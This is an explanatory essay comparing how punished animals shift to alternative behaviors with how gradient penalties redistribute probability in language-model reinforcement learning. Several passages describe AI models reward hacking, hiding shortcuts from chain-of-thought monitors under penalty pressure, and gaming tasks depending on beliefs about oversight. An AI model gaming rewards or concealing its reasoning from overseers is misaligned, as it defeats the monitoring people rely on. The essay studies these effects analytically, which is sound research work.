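# How punished animals and penalized AI models shift to the nearest behavior that escapes the penalty

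## Punishment, training penalties and the claim that they work alike

When a trainer punishes a behavior, the learner does something else instead, often something the trainer didn't intend. Psychologists have studied these replacement behaviors in pigeons, rats and gerbils since at least the early 1960s. Developers of AI models have seen something similar. A model penalized for an unwanted output during training may then produce less of that output and more of a similar one that escapes the penalty.

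The comparison is between an experiment on pigeons and a training run for an AI model. A pigeon that pecks a key, a small disc in the wall of its chamber, for grain sometimes misses and hits the wall. *Enhancement of off-key pecking by on-key punishment* (Dunham, Mariner and Adams, 1969) reports that when pecks on the key produced shocks, pecks on the wall beside it became more frequent. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage reproduced in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which pressure against shortcuts reached the reasoning that a model wrote out while working. Over the run, terms connected with shortcuts became 61 percent rarer, while solutions with the marks of a shortcut became 26 percent more common.

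### Punishment in the laboratory

In this literature, a response is any behavior that an experimenter can count or time, such as a peck, a lever press or a bout of drinking. Its baseline rate is how often the animal makes it before the shocks begin. A shock is contingent on the response if the response produces it, and noncontingent if it comes on a timer regardless of what the animal is doing. Punishment is a procedure in which an unpleasant event follows a response and the response becomes less frequent.

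Psychologists have not always assumed the second half of that definition. In 1913, Edward Thorndike held in his "law of effect" that an annoying outcome weakens the response before it just as a satisfying outcome strengthens it. By 1932 he had concluded that punishment weakened responses little or not at all. Church (1963) reviewed the experiments in *The Varied Effects of Punishment on Behavior* and defined punishment by the contingency alone, without requiring that the response weaken, because in some studies the punished response soon recovered and in a few it grew stronger.

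The usual check is to give a second group of animals the same shocks at times unrelated to what they do. If both groups slow down equally, the shocks have upset the animals in general, and the link between response and shock had no effect. Church concluded that shocks suppress a response more when they are contingent on it than when they are not, although shock itself can increase or decrease a response depending on the conditions. The same caution applies to any behavior that increases, because an agitated bird might peck more at everything without shifting from one target to another.

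To detect a shift, an experimenter has to record more than the punished response. Most early studies measured only one response and treated the rest of the session as "not responding". Dunham (1971), in *Punishment*, proposed recording several behaviors at once, using the example of an imaginary gerbil that spends 60 percent of a half-hour session shredding paper, 30 percent eating and 10 percent drinking. If the gerbil is then shocked for eating, shredding and drinking are alternative responses, meaning behaviors other than the punished one that the animal can perform in the same situation.

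An alternative response need not be the intended behavior, which is what the trainer wants in place of the penalized one. The pigeon experiment had no intended behavior, because the experimenters kept rewarding the pecks with food while punishing them with shocks and were not trying to teach the bird anything else. AI developers nearly always have an intended behavior in mind, usually an honest attempt at the task, so a model can escape the penalty and still not do what they want.

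### Penalties in reinforcement learning

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It writes by sampling tokens from those probabilities one after another. The model's policy is the set of probabilities it gives to its possible outputs in a given situation. To change the policy, reinforcement learning has the model sample an output and uses a rule to give that output a numerical score. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine the probabilities, so that high-scoring outputs become more probable and low-scoring outputs less probable.

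*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple version of a gradient penalty, a negative training signal that changes a model's weights so that the penalized output becomes less likely. The models attempted mathematics problems, and an automatic checker gave +1 to a correct response and −1 to an incorrect one. Training tries to raise the average score, which for one prompt is the sum of r(x,y) · π(y|x) over all possible outputs, where π(y|x) is the probability of output y given prompt x and r(x,y) is its score. An output with a score of −1 lowers that sum in proportion to its probability, so the weight update makes it less probable. The penalty is a number that affects the model only through this update, and nothing in the procedure requires the model to feel anything.

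Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes the chain of thought as a place where people can read how the model got to its answer. As the title suggests, it can leave out things that influenced the answer. Scoring can apply to the chain of thought, to the final answer or action, or to both. A rule that makes certain sentences in the reasoning less likely may not make the action that used to follow them any less likely.

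The actions that matter most here are cases of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high training score through a shortcut its designers did not want. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognizes the test inputs and prints the expected results without computing them. If the model keeps taking such shortcuts but its chain of thought no longer shows them, researchers call this obfuscated reward hacking. It is worse than open reward hacking for anyone who monitors the model by reading its reasoning.

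### Two claims in one

The claim "Punish one thing and another takes its place" combines a statement that is true by arithmetic with one that might well be false.

Part of the shift is arithmetic, because when one behavior falls, some other behavior must rise. An animal's session has a fixed length, and if "doing nothing" counts as an activity, as it does in Dunham's scheme, the shares of time add up to one. Less time spent eating means more time spent on something else. A model's policy has the same property, because the probabilities of all its possible outputs sum to one. These totals stay the same whichever change causes the other, so observing that some other behavior increased is no evidence for any theory of punishment. Dunham complained that nearly every theory of the time held that a punished response declines *because* an alternative grows and crowds it out, yet researchers had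 mostly inferred the alternative from the absence of the punished response, without measuring it.

The arithmetic applies only to shares of a total within one situation. It does not require a pigeon that stops pecking the key to peck something else, since the bird could stand still. It also cannot explain an increase in a different situation. Brethower and Reynolds (1962), in *A facilitative effect of punishment on unpunished behavior*, gave two pigeons food for pecking during each of two stimuli and punished pecks during only one of them. When punished pecking fell, unpunished pecking during the other stimulus generally rose. Time freed during one stimulus cannot be used during the other, so a shared time budget cannot be the whole explanation.

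The part of the claim that could be false is that the nearest behavior that escapes the penalty becomes more common, rather than the intended behavior. Suppose a model has three ways of handling a task, with the invented probabilities in the first column below, and training penalizes shortcuts that the model discusses in its reasoning.

| Output | Before the penalty | After: shift to the nearest escape | After: shift to the intended behavior |
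|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, discussed in the reasoning | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Honest solution | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Every column sums to one, and the penalty removes the same amount of the discussed shortcut in both outcomes. A developer who looked only at the penalized output could not tell the two outcomes apart.

Real training sometimes produces the outcome in the last column. Zhu and colleagues trained models only on their wrong answers, with no reward for right ones, and the models became better at mathematics, often matching methods that use both signals. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) generalizes from this result, arguing that because errors, unlike correct responses, can be listed, it is more efficient to rule them out and let probability shift to the remaining responses. This argument holds for errors that the penalty covers.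 An automatic checker for mathematics catches nearly every wrong answer, whatever its form, so the remaining answers are mostly right. But a penalty on *talk* of shortcuts still permits a model to take a shortcut without mentioning it, and the argument gives no reason to expect the honest solution instead.

### What the shift depends on

Whether behavior shifts to the nearest alternative that escapes the penalty depends on whether the motive or reward persists, which behaviors the penalty covers, what alternatives are available, and what rule selects among them.

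Church distinguished punishment-training, in which the response still produces both food and shock, from punishment-extinction, in which the shock continues but the food has stopped. The pigeon was in punishment-training, and so is a model that is penalized for how it writes about shortcuts that still earn a high task score. The persisting reward matters because redistributing probability would often do little harm by itself. In the example above, if the freed 0.4 of probability were split between the two alternatives in proportion to their existing shares, the unmentioned shortcut would rise only to 0.18 and the honest solution to 0.72, while shortcuts of both kinds together would fall from 0.6 to 0.28. In Google's run, however, shortcut-like solutions increased, and the obvious candidate for the cause is the score they earned.

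The two cases differ in what the new behavior earns. A pigeon that pecks the wall avoids the shock but gets no grain, because the wall does not work the feeder. A model that takes a shortcut without mentioning it avoids the penalty and still collects the full reward. A model's "motive" is also harder to identify than a bird's hunger. The Alignment Forum post *why do models task game* tested for motives experimentally and found that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro gamed a task depended causally on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability and credit for partial success. A fixed habit of cutting corners would not vary with those beliefs.

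Penalty coverage is the set of behaviors that trigger the penalty, which may be narrower than the set the trainer wants gone. For the pigeon, the boundary was the edge of the key, but it can be much finer. In *Two types of pigeon key pecking*, Schwartz (1977) made shocks depend on the duration of a peck, punishing pecks of 35 to 50 milliseconds in some phases and 10 to 25 milliseconds in others. The long pecks declined, but the short ones did not. Coverage therefore limits what a punishment can suppress, but some covered behaviors may not decline.

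There also has to be another behavior to shift to. In both of the opening cases, the replacement was present before the penalty took effect. The pigeon was already missing the key from time to time, and at the start of Google's run, according to the figures Cheng quotes, 11.2 percent of the model's reward hacks already went unmentioned. A model's replacement behavior almost has to be present beforehand, because training can score only the outputs that the model happens to sample. Zhu and colleagues describe training on penalties alone as refining what a model can already do more than adding new behavior. In an animal, however, the punishment itself can add an alternative that was absent at baseline. Dunham observed that shock made gerbils bite and chew the grid floor of the chamber.

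The least settled question is which alternative behavior will increase. Dunham proposed that it is the response most often, or for longest, associated with the absence of shock. For networks, the answer depends partly on how probable the penalized output was relative to the alternatives. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) derives that penalizing the model's most probable token can spread probability more evenly, while penalizing a less probable token can concentrate probability on the most probable one. Those results concern single tokens and fall well short of explaining why a whole pattern of behavior becomes more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published in December 2026, offers a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a model's traits more or less frequent, and describes the existing discussion as mostly qualitative.

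Which alternative replaces the penalized behavior depends on its record of safety from shock in Dunham's rule, and on its existing probability in the result about tokens. Neither criterion requires the alternative to resemble the penalized behavior. If the nearest escape does tend to replace that behavior, it must be because similar behaviors also tend to be safe, probable or well rewarded, and that has to be checked separately for animals and for networks.

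## Which behavior increases when an animal is punished for another

When Dunham and colleagues shocked pigeons for pecking a key, the birds shifted to pecking the wall beside it with the same movement. The birds were working on a variable-interval schedule, which delivers food for the first key peck after an unpredictable wait. The pecks at the wall became less frequent again when the experimenters stopped the shocks, so it is unlikely that the birds' aim was simply getting worse as the experiment went on.

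Dunham later described the finding as serendipitous. It does not settle which behavior increases under punishment, because a count of pecks cannot show whether a bird also preened more or turned its back on the key. The birds may have pecked the wall more because hitting it resembles hitting the key, or because they already had a habit of missing the key. To separate these explanations, an experimenter needs to measure several alternative responses that vary in how common they are and how closely they resemble the punished one.

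### Timing every activity

Dunham proposed the multiple-response baseline method in 1971. An animal is alone in a chamber with several activities available, none of which it was trained to perform. An observer times each activity and divides its total time by the length of the session to get the activity's probability. Once these probabilities are stable from day to day, the experimenter starts punishing one activity with a shock and continues to time them all.

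In such a chamber, punishing one activity also makes the others a means of avoiding shock. If Dunham's imaginary gerbil is shocked for eating, the more time it spends shredding paper, the fewer shocks it gets. Psychologists had already studied a similar arrangement, called Sidman avoidance, in which a response chosen by the experimenter postpones the next shock. Dunham noticed that ordinary punishment unintentionally sets up a version of this for every unpunished activity at once.

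He proposed two rules for what the animal does next:

1. The response most often associated with the start of a shock, or the one that predicts a shock soonest, becomes less probable and stays below its baseline.
2. The response most often associated with the absence of shock, or the one that predicts its absence for longest, becomes more probable and stays above its baseline.

The second rule is bolder because it predicts which single behavior will increase. Some theories of the time implied only that something other than the punished response would increase, not whether one alternative would or all of them. In practice, the behavior that Dunham's rule predicts will increase is usually the one the animal already does most. A gerbil that spends most of its time shredding has more chances to learn that shredding is safe than to learn the same about any other behavior.

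The part of the rule about time matters for behavior that the shock sets off. If an animal bites something whenever it gets a shock, the biting always comes at the start of the wait for the next one, so biting predicts a longer stretch of safety than anything else the animal does. Dunham pointed to monkeys that Morse, Mead and Kelleher (1967) had shocked at fixed intervals regardless of what the animals did. The monkeys bit a rubber tube after each shock, and over extended training the biting increased until it filled the interval. Dunham also saw that he could test his explanation by making shocks equally likely at every moment. No behavior could then predict a safe period, and biting should lose its advantage. He had not yet begun any such experiments at the time.

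### Two rats and nine gerbils

Dunham used two rats in an early approximation to the method. A rat that presses a lever for food on a variable-interval schedule will drink excessive amounts of water if it has a drinking tube, so pressing and drinking together take up a large part of the session. Dunham shocked one rat for pressing and the other for drinking. He kept the shock mild, at 0.2 milliamperes for half a second, to minimize interference from reactions to the shock itself.

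In both rats the punished response dropped at once, while the other response faltered and then climbed above its earlier level. The rat shocked for pressing drank even more than its already abnormal amount, which surprised Dunham. After 14 sessions without shock, he swapped the punishments and saw much the same pattern. The exception was that the second rat's drinking did not consistently exceed its earlier level, possibly because it was already drinking nearly as much as it could.

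This experiment has two limitations. When the shocks stopped, pressing and drinking both rose above their original baselines, so some of the changes were unrelated to escaping a current punishment. And because the experiment recorded only one alternative behavior for each rat, it can't rule out that the shocks agitated the rats and made them do more of everything that did not bring a shock.

Kennedy Munavi, working in Dunham's laboratory, then tested the second possibility with nine gerbils. Each gerbil spent 30 minutes a day in a chamber with food pellets, a drinking tube and a supply of adding-machine paper. The animals had been given 80 percent of their usual food and got no water outside the sessions. They spent about 25 of the 30 minutes shredding paper, eating and drinking, in that order of preference. An observer timed them through a one-way window.

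Three of the gerbils then got shocks for eating, three for shredding and three for drinking. The shock was again 0.2 milliamperes for half a second. It came as soon as the gerbil started the activity and then every two seconds until the gerbil stopped. A gerbil that ate less in the chamber because of the shocks got the missing food an hour after the session, so that hunger did not build up from day to day. The experimenters did not reward any particular alternative activity.

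The shock provoked the animals to bite the metal floor bars, which nobody had planned to measure. The observer began timing this grid biting only after four of the nine animals had finished their first punishment session, so first-session figures exist for only the other five.

| Punished activity | Alternative that rose above its baseline |
|---|---|
| Eating | Paper shredding, in all three gerbils |
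| Paper shredding | Grid biting, in all three gerbils |
| Drinking | Paper shredding in two gerbils, grid biting in one |

In every gerbil, the punished activity decreased and only one alternative rose above its baseline. If the shocks had caused general arousal, several alternatives should have increased. Gerbils shocked for eating also kept drinking their usual amount, which would be unlikely if fear of the shocks had suppressed their appetites in general.

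Similarity predicts these results poorly. Drinking is arguably the activity in this chamber most like eating, but the gerbils that stopped eating did not drink more. They shredded more paper, which they already did more than anything else.

Dunham's second rule predicts better. He expected the behavior that increased to be either shredding, because it was so common, or grid biting, because it came right after a shock and so preceded the longest gap between shocks. All nine gerbils fit this prediction. If each had settled at random on one of its three alternatives, all nine would fit about once in 300 tries. But the gerbils preferred shredding from the start, so beating random choice is weak evidence for the rule. The rule also doesn't predict which of the two behaviors will increase. In one gerbil shocked for eating, biting was at first more common than shredding, then died out as shredding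 rose. Among the gerbils shocked for drinking, some shifted to shredding and others to biting. The rule is consistent with either result because it depends on both how often a behavior is safe and for how long, without specifying how to weigh them. Dunham himself called the rules tentative and hoped that more precise measurement would refine them.

### Whether the new behavior drives out the old one

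Dunham was arguing against theories in which a growing alternative crowds out the punished response. These theories differed on where the alternative came from. Estes and Skinner (1941) thought it was an emotional reaction to shock. In their account, the animal comes to have the same reaction to whatever usually precedes the shock, and the reaction interferes with the punished behavior. Miller and Dollard (1941) thought that relief at the end of a shock rewards whatever the animal is doing at that moment, and that the rewarded behavior then competes with the punished one.

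In the 1940s and 1950s, Dinsmoor and Mowrer each proposed a two-step process. In Dinsmoor's version, the bodily sensations of making the punished response become unpleasant because a shock often follows them. Anything else the animal does that interrupts those sensations brings relief, so the animal does it more often. Mowrer's version involves learned fear instead of unpleasant sensations.

The two-step theories are hard to test. Schuster and Rachlin (1968) objected that all the critical events are supposed to happen inside the animal, where nobody can observe them. Dunham added that an increase in any alternative behavior could count as evidence for the theories.

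Gerbils bite the grid after a shock more often than they do anything else, so under the one-step theories grid biting is the most likely competing response. These theories predict that it should increase and persist while the punished activity stays suppressed. It did in the gerbils shocked for shredding, but in others it gradually faded as the punishment continued, even though the punished activity remained suppressed.

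Dunham used timing to argue against the two-step theories. The punished activity fell very quickly, while the alternative that eventually replaced it first dipped and then rose slowly, so the rise could not have caused the fall.

This is convincing about shredding but less conclusive about grid biting, which appeared in the first session, just as the punished activity was falling. A defender of the older theory could say that biting crowded out eating at first and shredding did so later. First-session records of biting would help test this, but they are missing for four of the nine gerbils. The gerbils also spent around five minutes of each baseline session on activities that nobody timed. Still, this defense requires two different competing behaviors, with shredding increasing as biting declines, to explain a suppression that lasted throughout.

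Dunham concluded that the same training has two separate effects. The animal learns to hold back behaviors that predict shock, and it learns to do more of the behavior that predicts the absence of shock. If he was right, a trainer can suppress a behavior well before a stable replacement develops.

### Safety from shock or existing preference

An animal's most frequent activity is usually also the one it most often finds safe, so the gerbil results fit two explanations. The animal may be avoiding shock, or it may be filling the freed-up time with what it already likes to do.

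In 1972 Dunham reported that each unpunished activity kept a constant share of the time available to it, so it increased only because the animal spent less time on the punished activity. In gerbil experiments published in 1982, only the most probable alternative increased. If shocks stop the imaginary gerbil from eating altogether, the two patterns lead to different changes in its other activities.

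| Activity | Before punishment | After: constant shares | After: only the most probable alternative grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shredding | 60% | 86% | 90% |
| Eating (punished) | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Drinking | 10% | 14% | 10% |

For constant shares, the calculation divides each remaining activity's original share of the session by the 70 percent that the gerbil did not spend eating, so shredding takes 60/70 of the session and drinking 10/70. In both patterns, most of the freed time goes to shredding, and the two predictions for shredding are only four points apart. Drinking distinguishes the patterns better because it grows by more than two fifths under constant shares and not at all in the other pattern. An experimenter who timed only shredding could easily mistake one pattern for the other.

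More evidence supports the selective pattern, since a single behavior also increased in each of Munavi's nine gerbils. This account may not be final, because later work on restricted activities proposed a broader definition of "selective substitution" to describe more accurately how animals reorganize their time.

In one of the 1982 experiments, the researchers punished an activity, and in two others they only restricted it. In both cases, the most probable alternative activity increased and the others did not.

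A gerbil turns to its favorite alternative even when an experimenter merely restricts its eating, which weakens the idea that a punished gerbil does so to avoid shock. Under restriction, no activity brings a shock, so shredding is no safer than drinking. If an existing preference and some spare time can produce the shift without shock, avoidance is not needed to explain the same shift with shock.

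Avoidance may still explain part of what happens under punishment, because two procedures can produce the same result for different reasons. Spare time also does not explain why the gerbils that were shocked for shredding started biting the floor. Eating was their most common alternative at baseline, so a rule based only on existing preference would have predicted more eating.

In the same experiments, the response that had been most likely to follow the punished one during baseline sessions also declined, and it declined under restriction too. This is the opposite of a shift to the nearest behavior, at least if "nearest" means next in sequence. If a gerbil tends to drink just after it eats, for example, suppressing its eating would tend to suppress its drinking as well, even though drinking never brought a shock. A trainer who wanted to keep such unpunished behaviors would need to know what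 the animal usually does after the punished one.

### Alternatives that earn the same reward

The gerbils' alternatives did not replace what the punished activity had provided. Shredding paper, for example, does not feed a hungry gerbil. In other experiments, the animal or person could earn the same reward without being punished, which is closer to the situation of someone who wants the benefit without the penalty.

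The two pigeons in the study by Brethower and Reynolds could avoid punishment by waiting for the stimulus during which pecking was not punished. Their unpunished pecking rose as their punished pecking fell, an effect psychologists call behavioral contrast, and it generally fell when punished pecking increased. The replacement was the same peck for the same food, only at a different time. It was also safe, so the experiment cannot show whether the birds shifted to it because it was similar or because it was safe. The experiment does show the danger of measuring behavior only where the punishment applies. A trainer who watched the birds only during the punished stimulus would have overestimated how much their pecking had fallen overall.

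People shift in a similar way when the penalty is money. Klapes (2016), in *Testing the Validity of a Matching Law-Based Estimation of Punishment Sensitivity*, describes an experiment by Rasmussen and Newland (2008) in which people used a computer program to earn four cents at a time from two alternatives, each on its own variable-interval schedule. In the punished condition, responding on one of the alternatives also cost them four cents from time to time. The analysis used an equation called the generalized matching law:

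log(B₁/B₂) = a · log(r₁/r₂) + log b

B₁ and B₂ are the numbers of responses a person makes on the two alternatives, and r₁ and r₂ are the numbers of rewards the person gets from them. The value a measures how closely the division of responses follows the division of rewards. The value b measures any bias toward one alternative that the reward rates do not explain. If b is 1 and both alternatives give the same number of rewards, the person responds equally often on each.

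Without losses, the five participants showed almost no bias. When one alternative carried losses, the bias parameter b fell to about a third of its former value, which means that at equal rates of reward, participants chose the loss-free alternative about three times as often as the other. They did not abandon the penalized alternative, which still produced rewards. Some of this shift follows from there being only two alternatives, since a smaller share for one means a larger share for the other, but the size of the bias measures how strongly the losses counted against the gains.

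Klapes gives reasons to distrust the exact figure. In the punished condition, the equation explained less than 85 percent of the variance for four of the five participants, below what researchers in this field usually expect. One possible reason is that the experiment used three pairings of reward rates instead of the usual five. Another is that punishing one alternative disrupts the process by which people match their behavior to rewards. Klapes changed the procedure over three experiments and still did not get consistently good fits.

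The evidence that losses affect behavior more than gains is stronger than the evidence for how much more. In *Asymmetry of Gains and Losses in Human Decision-Making and Choice*, Ventura (2022) found that losses had the larger effect in nearly all participants, though individuals differed strikingly. Punishment markedly disrupted most participants' sensitivity to rewards, but increased it in 33 percent of those choosing for money and 42 percent of those choosing for food. A penalty can therefore move two people toward the same alternative while making one more sensitive to its rewards and the other less.

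A person has to work out which action brings the penalty before they can shift away from it. In *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning*, 135 people played a game in which they clicked on two planets, and each click had a 50 percent chance of earning 100 points. Later, clicks on one planet also had a 20 percent chance of bringing up a signal that announced an attack, which took a fifth of the player's points. Clicks on the other planet brought up a harmless signal equally often. Overall, the players learned to avoid the punished planet. As the title indicates, those who remained insensitive to the punishment did so because they had not learned the connection between their clicks and their losses.

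On a random half of the signals, players could also give up 50 points for a shield that blocked any loss. A player with the shield could keep clicking the punished planet without losing points to the attack. Laboratory animals have found similar protections that experimenters did not intend.

### Escapes through the apparatus

Many shock experiments deliver the current through a floor of parallel metal bars. The animal is shocked only if its body connects two bars at different voltages, so it gets no shock if it touches a single bar or only bars at the same voltage. Experimenters often add a scrambler, which keeps changing the bars' voltages so that no combination stays safe for long.

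In Web of Stories' *The cleverest rat*, recorded in 2011, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky told a story about a cage that an experimenter built at Harvard when Minsky was a student there. The odd-numbered wires in the floor carried a positive voltage and the even-numbered wires a negative one, and a rat that pressed the wrong button got a shock through its feet. This more or less worked at first, but the next day the rat was going all over the cage and eating the food without getting a shock, because it had learned to step only on the even-numbered wires.

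Minsky thought this was far harder than anything the experiment was meant to teach. The rat no longer had a reason to stop pressing the wrong button, because it had disabled the penalty and kept the food. This would be the closest animal parallel to a learner that keeps both the forbidden behavior and its reward, but it is an anecdote. Minsky told it decades later, was not sure whose experiment it was, and said the researchers abandoned it without investigating what the rat had done.

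Knutson recorded a less perfect escape in detail in *The effects of shocking one member of a pair of rats* (1971), a study of the fighting that shock provokes between rats. In each of five pairs, one rat wore insulating boots on its hind feet and hung in a harness that kept its front paws off the floor. The other rat got half-second shocks 20 times a minute for ten minutes. The shocks came regardless of what it did, so they were not strictly punishment.

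At first the shocked rats ran about, reared up, bumped into their partners and tried to climb on them. Within the first session, each had begun to settle into its own posture. Typically the rat stood upright with one hind leg on a single bar, and it could usually keep its balance only by leaning or climbing on its insulated partner. This prevented some of the shocks, and the rats kept to the posture even though they still received more than half of them. They seldom attacked the partner they were leaning on, and no rat responded with an attack to more than 36 of the 200 shocks in a session.

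How easily an animal can find such an escape depends on the equipment. *Measurement of current flow through the rat* (Imada, Mino and colleagues, 1981) discusses an earlier experiment by researchers who proposed that rats learn to reduce the current passing through them. That experiment used a fairly large box and unscrambled shocks lasting five seconds, which gave the rats more opportunity to find a safe pair of bars.

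Imada and colleagues removed those opportunities. Their box was too small for a rat to escape by jumping and too narrow for it to sit in line with the bars, and the shocks were scrambled and lasted one second. They gave 29 rats 90 shocks each over three days. About half the rats heard a five-second tone before every shock, giving them time to get into a better position, but they did not use it. Over the last five shocks, slightly more current flowed through the warned rats than through the unwarned ones, and the two groups did not differ reliably in how many feet they had on the floor when the shock began.

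With enough practice, some rats learn to shorten the shock even when it is difficult. Imada and colleagues also report on four rats in the same laboratory that got 720 shocks a day for 55 days, each lasting 300 milliseconds and coming five seconds apart. Three gradually began rearing and then jumping in anticipation of the shock, with no obvious benefit. The fourth suddenly began to jump on the sixteenth day, after more than 10,000 shocks, and its jumps cut its contact with the current to about 180 milliseconds.

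An animal can also leave if the experimenter gives it a way out. Researchers found that punishment may drive an animal away even when the same punishment does little to suppress the response in an animal that has to stay. So a punishment's weak effect in a closed chamber does not reliably predict its effect in an open one.

Texas State University's *Use of Electric Shock in Research Animals* (2020) warns that animals may avoid shock by retreating to parts of the apparatus that carry no current, such as the edges of the chamber. It says they are more likely to do this when the task is too difficult to learn quickly, and that escaping the shock should not require complex or skilled maneuvers. Experimenters can therefore reduce these retreats by making the intended response easier, as well as by closing the gaps in the floor.

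## How a gradient penalty moves probability to other outputs

Dunham had to watch his gerbils to learn which activity would replace the punished one. For a neural network, a short calculation using only the model's output probabilities and the size of the penalty gives the first step of the answer. The largest share of the probability taken from the penalized output goes to the alternative that was already most likely, whether or not the two are similar. Real networks depart from this calculation for two main reasons. Their outputs share weights, so penalizing one can also lower the probability of others, and some training methods penalize outputs that the model would almost never have produced.

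### One penalty on one output

A language model computes a number called a logit, written z, for each token that could come next. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

π_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one, so raising one logit lowers the probability of every other output even if the other logits don't change.

Suppose the model samples output a, and the training rule gives it an advantage A, meaning its score relative to some standard such as the average score of other attempts at the same prompt. The basic reinforcement learning update moves the model in the direction that increases A · log π_a. By the softmax formula, log π_a equals z_a − log Σ_j exp(z_j). The derivative of the first term with respect to z_i is 1 for the sampled output and 0 for all others, and the derivative of the second term is π_i.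 If training could adjust the logits directly, with a step size η, each logit would therefore change by

Δz_i = ηA(1[i=a] − π_i)

where 1[i=a] is 1 for the sampled output and 0 otherwise. When A is negative, the sampled output's logit falls, and every other logit rises in proportion to that output's current probability.

Suppose a network chooses shredding with probability 0.6, eating with 0.3 and drinking with 0.1, using the numbers from Dunham's imaginary gerbil. It samples shredding and gets a penalty, with A = −1 and η = 1. (Real training takes much smaller steps.) The logit for shredding falls by 0.4, while the logits for eating and drinking rise by 0.3 and 0.1. Multiplying each old probability by the exponential of its logit change gives 0.402, 0.405 and 0.111. Dividing these by their sum, 0.918, gives new probabilities of 0.438, 0.441 and 0.120.

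Eating, the likelier alternative, gains 0.141 in probability, about seven times drinking's gain of 0.020. It would have gained only three times as much as drinking if the two had split the freed probability in proportion to their existing probabilities. The ratio is higher because the update raises eating's logit three times as much as drinking's, and the same logit increase adds more probability to an output that is already more likely.

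| Output | Start | One penalty on shredding | Same loss, shared in proportion | Three penalties on shredding | One penalty on drinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shredding | 0.600 | 0.438 | 0.438 | 0.074 | 0.710 |
| Eating | 0.300 | 0.441 | 0.421 | 0.828 | 0.263 |
| Drinking | 0.100 | 0.120 | 0.140 | 0.098 | 0.026 |

The advantage grows if the penalty is repeated. After three penalties on shredding, the probability of eating is 0.83, and the probability of drinking is slightly below its starting value, although drinking was never penalized.

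In the last column, the penalty falls on drinking, the least likely output. Drinking becomes less likely, but so does eating, and shredding gains more probability than drinking loses. For small steps, an unpenalized output gains probability if its probability plus that of the penalized output exceeds the sum of the squares of all the probabilities, which here is 0.46. With the penalty on drinking, the total for eating is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, so eating loses probability, while the total for shredding is 0.7, so shredding gains. The most likely alternative always meets this condition. Any other alternative can fail to meet it, and is more likely to fail when the penalized output was rare.

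### Scores for outputs that the model samples

In on-policy training, each update uses outputs that the current model has just produced. An output then gets penalized only as often as the model produces it. Averaged over the model's samples, the change in each logit is

Δz_i = ηπ_i(r_i − r̄)

where r_i is the score of output i and r̄ is the average score the model currently earns. Many algorithms subtract an average from the scores before each update, which makes the individual updates less noisy but leaves this overall average the same.

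Under on-policy training, a model is penalized less often as it learns to avoid the penalized behavior. Once the probability of shredding has fallen to 0.074, the model samples it about once in 14 attempts, and the other 13 attempts bring no penalty. Training on a fixed set of answers keeps penalizing an answer however rarely the model would now write it, because the answer stays in the dataset.

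The factor π_i also explains why on-policy training can't reinforce an output that the model never samples. If π_i is zero, the logit doesn't change, however high the output would have scored. The softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, but a very small one has nearly the same effect. An output with a probability of one in a thousand has less than a 1 percent chance of appearing among eight attempts at a prompt. Until it appears, its own score doesn't affect the update, and it can get only a tiny boost when the model is penalized for something else.

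*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives a similar limit for whole reasoning strategies. In its theoretical model, reinforcement learning amplifies all the valid strategies the starting model already has. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, reinforces only the strategies the examples demonstrate. A developer who wants a behavior the model never produces may therefore have to demonstrate it first.

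The earlier hypothetical model started with probabilities of 0.5 for a discussed shortcut, 0.1 for an unmentioned one and 0.4 for an honest solution. By the same arithmetic, one penalty on the discussed shortcut, with the same large step as before, lowers its probability to 0.300 and raises the unmentioned shortcut's to 0.109 and the honest solution's to 0.591. The honest solution gains about 20 times as much probability as the unmentioned shortcut.

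When the task score is included, the reward for shortcuts determines what eventually replaces the discussed shortcut. Suppose any shortcut scores 1 point, honest attempts average 0.5 because they sometimes fail, and the penalty for discussing a shortcut is 1 point. A discussed shortcut then nets 0. At first, the average update raises the logits of both the unmentioned shortcut and the honest solution. Once unmentioned shortcuts become more common than discussed ones, the model's average score passes 0.5, and the update starts lowering the honest solution's logit.

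### Training on wrong answers alone

Zhu and colleagues trained models only on wrong answers, which nearly isolates the effect of on-policy penalties. Their formula for a wrong token has the same pattern as the one above. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems, sampling eight attempts at each, and measured the share of test problems that the model solved at least once in a given number of attempts. For comparison, they trained the same model only on its right answers, and also with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common algorithm that uses both right and wrong answers and scores each against the other answers to the same prompt.

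| Training | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3% | 95.5% |

A model trained only with penalties for wrong answers scored within a point of one trained with GRPO on the first attempt, and matched the untrained model at 256 attempts. A model trained only on right answers scored nearly six points below the untrained model at 256 attempts. Rewarding one correct solution lowers the logits of all the others, including other correct ones, so the model settles on fewer ways of solving a problem. Penalizing a wrong solution leaves the other solutions available. The model's outputs stayed about as varied as the untrained model's throughout training on wrong answers, but quickly became less varied during training on right ones.

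Two details of the formula help limit the damage. If a wrong answer contains a token the model is almost certain of, such as a routine piece of grammar, the factor 1 − π_a is close to zero, so the penalty hardly changes that token's logit. And once the model stops getting a problem wrong, that problem causes no further updates.

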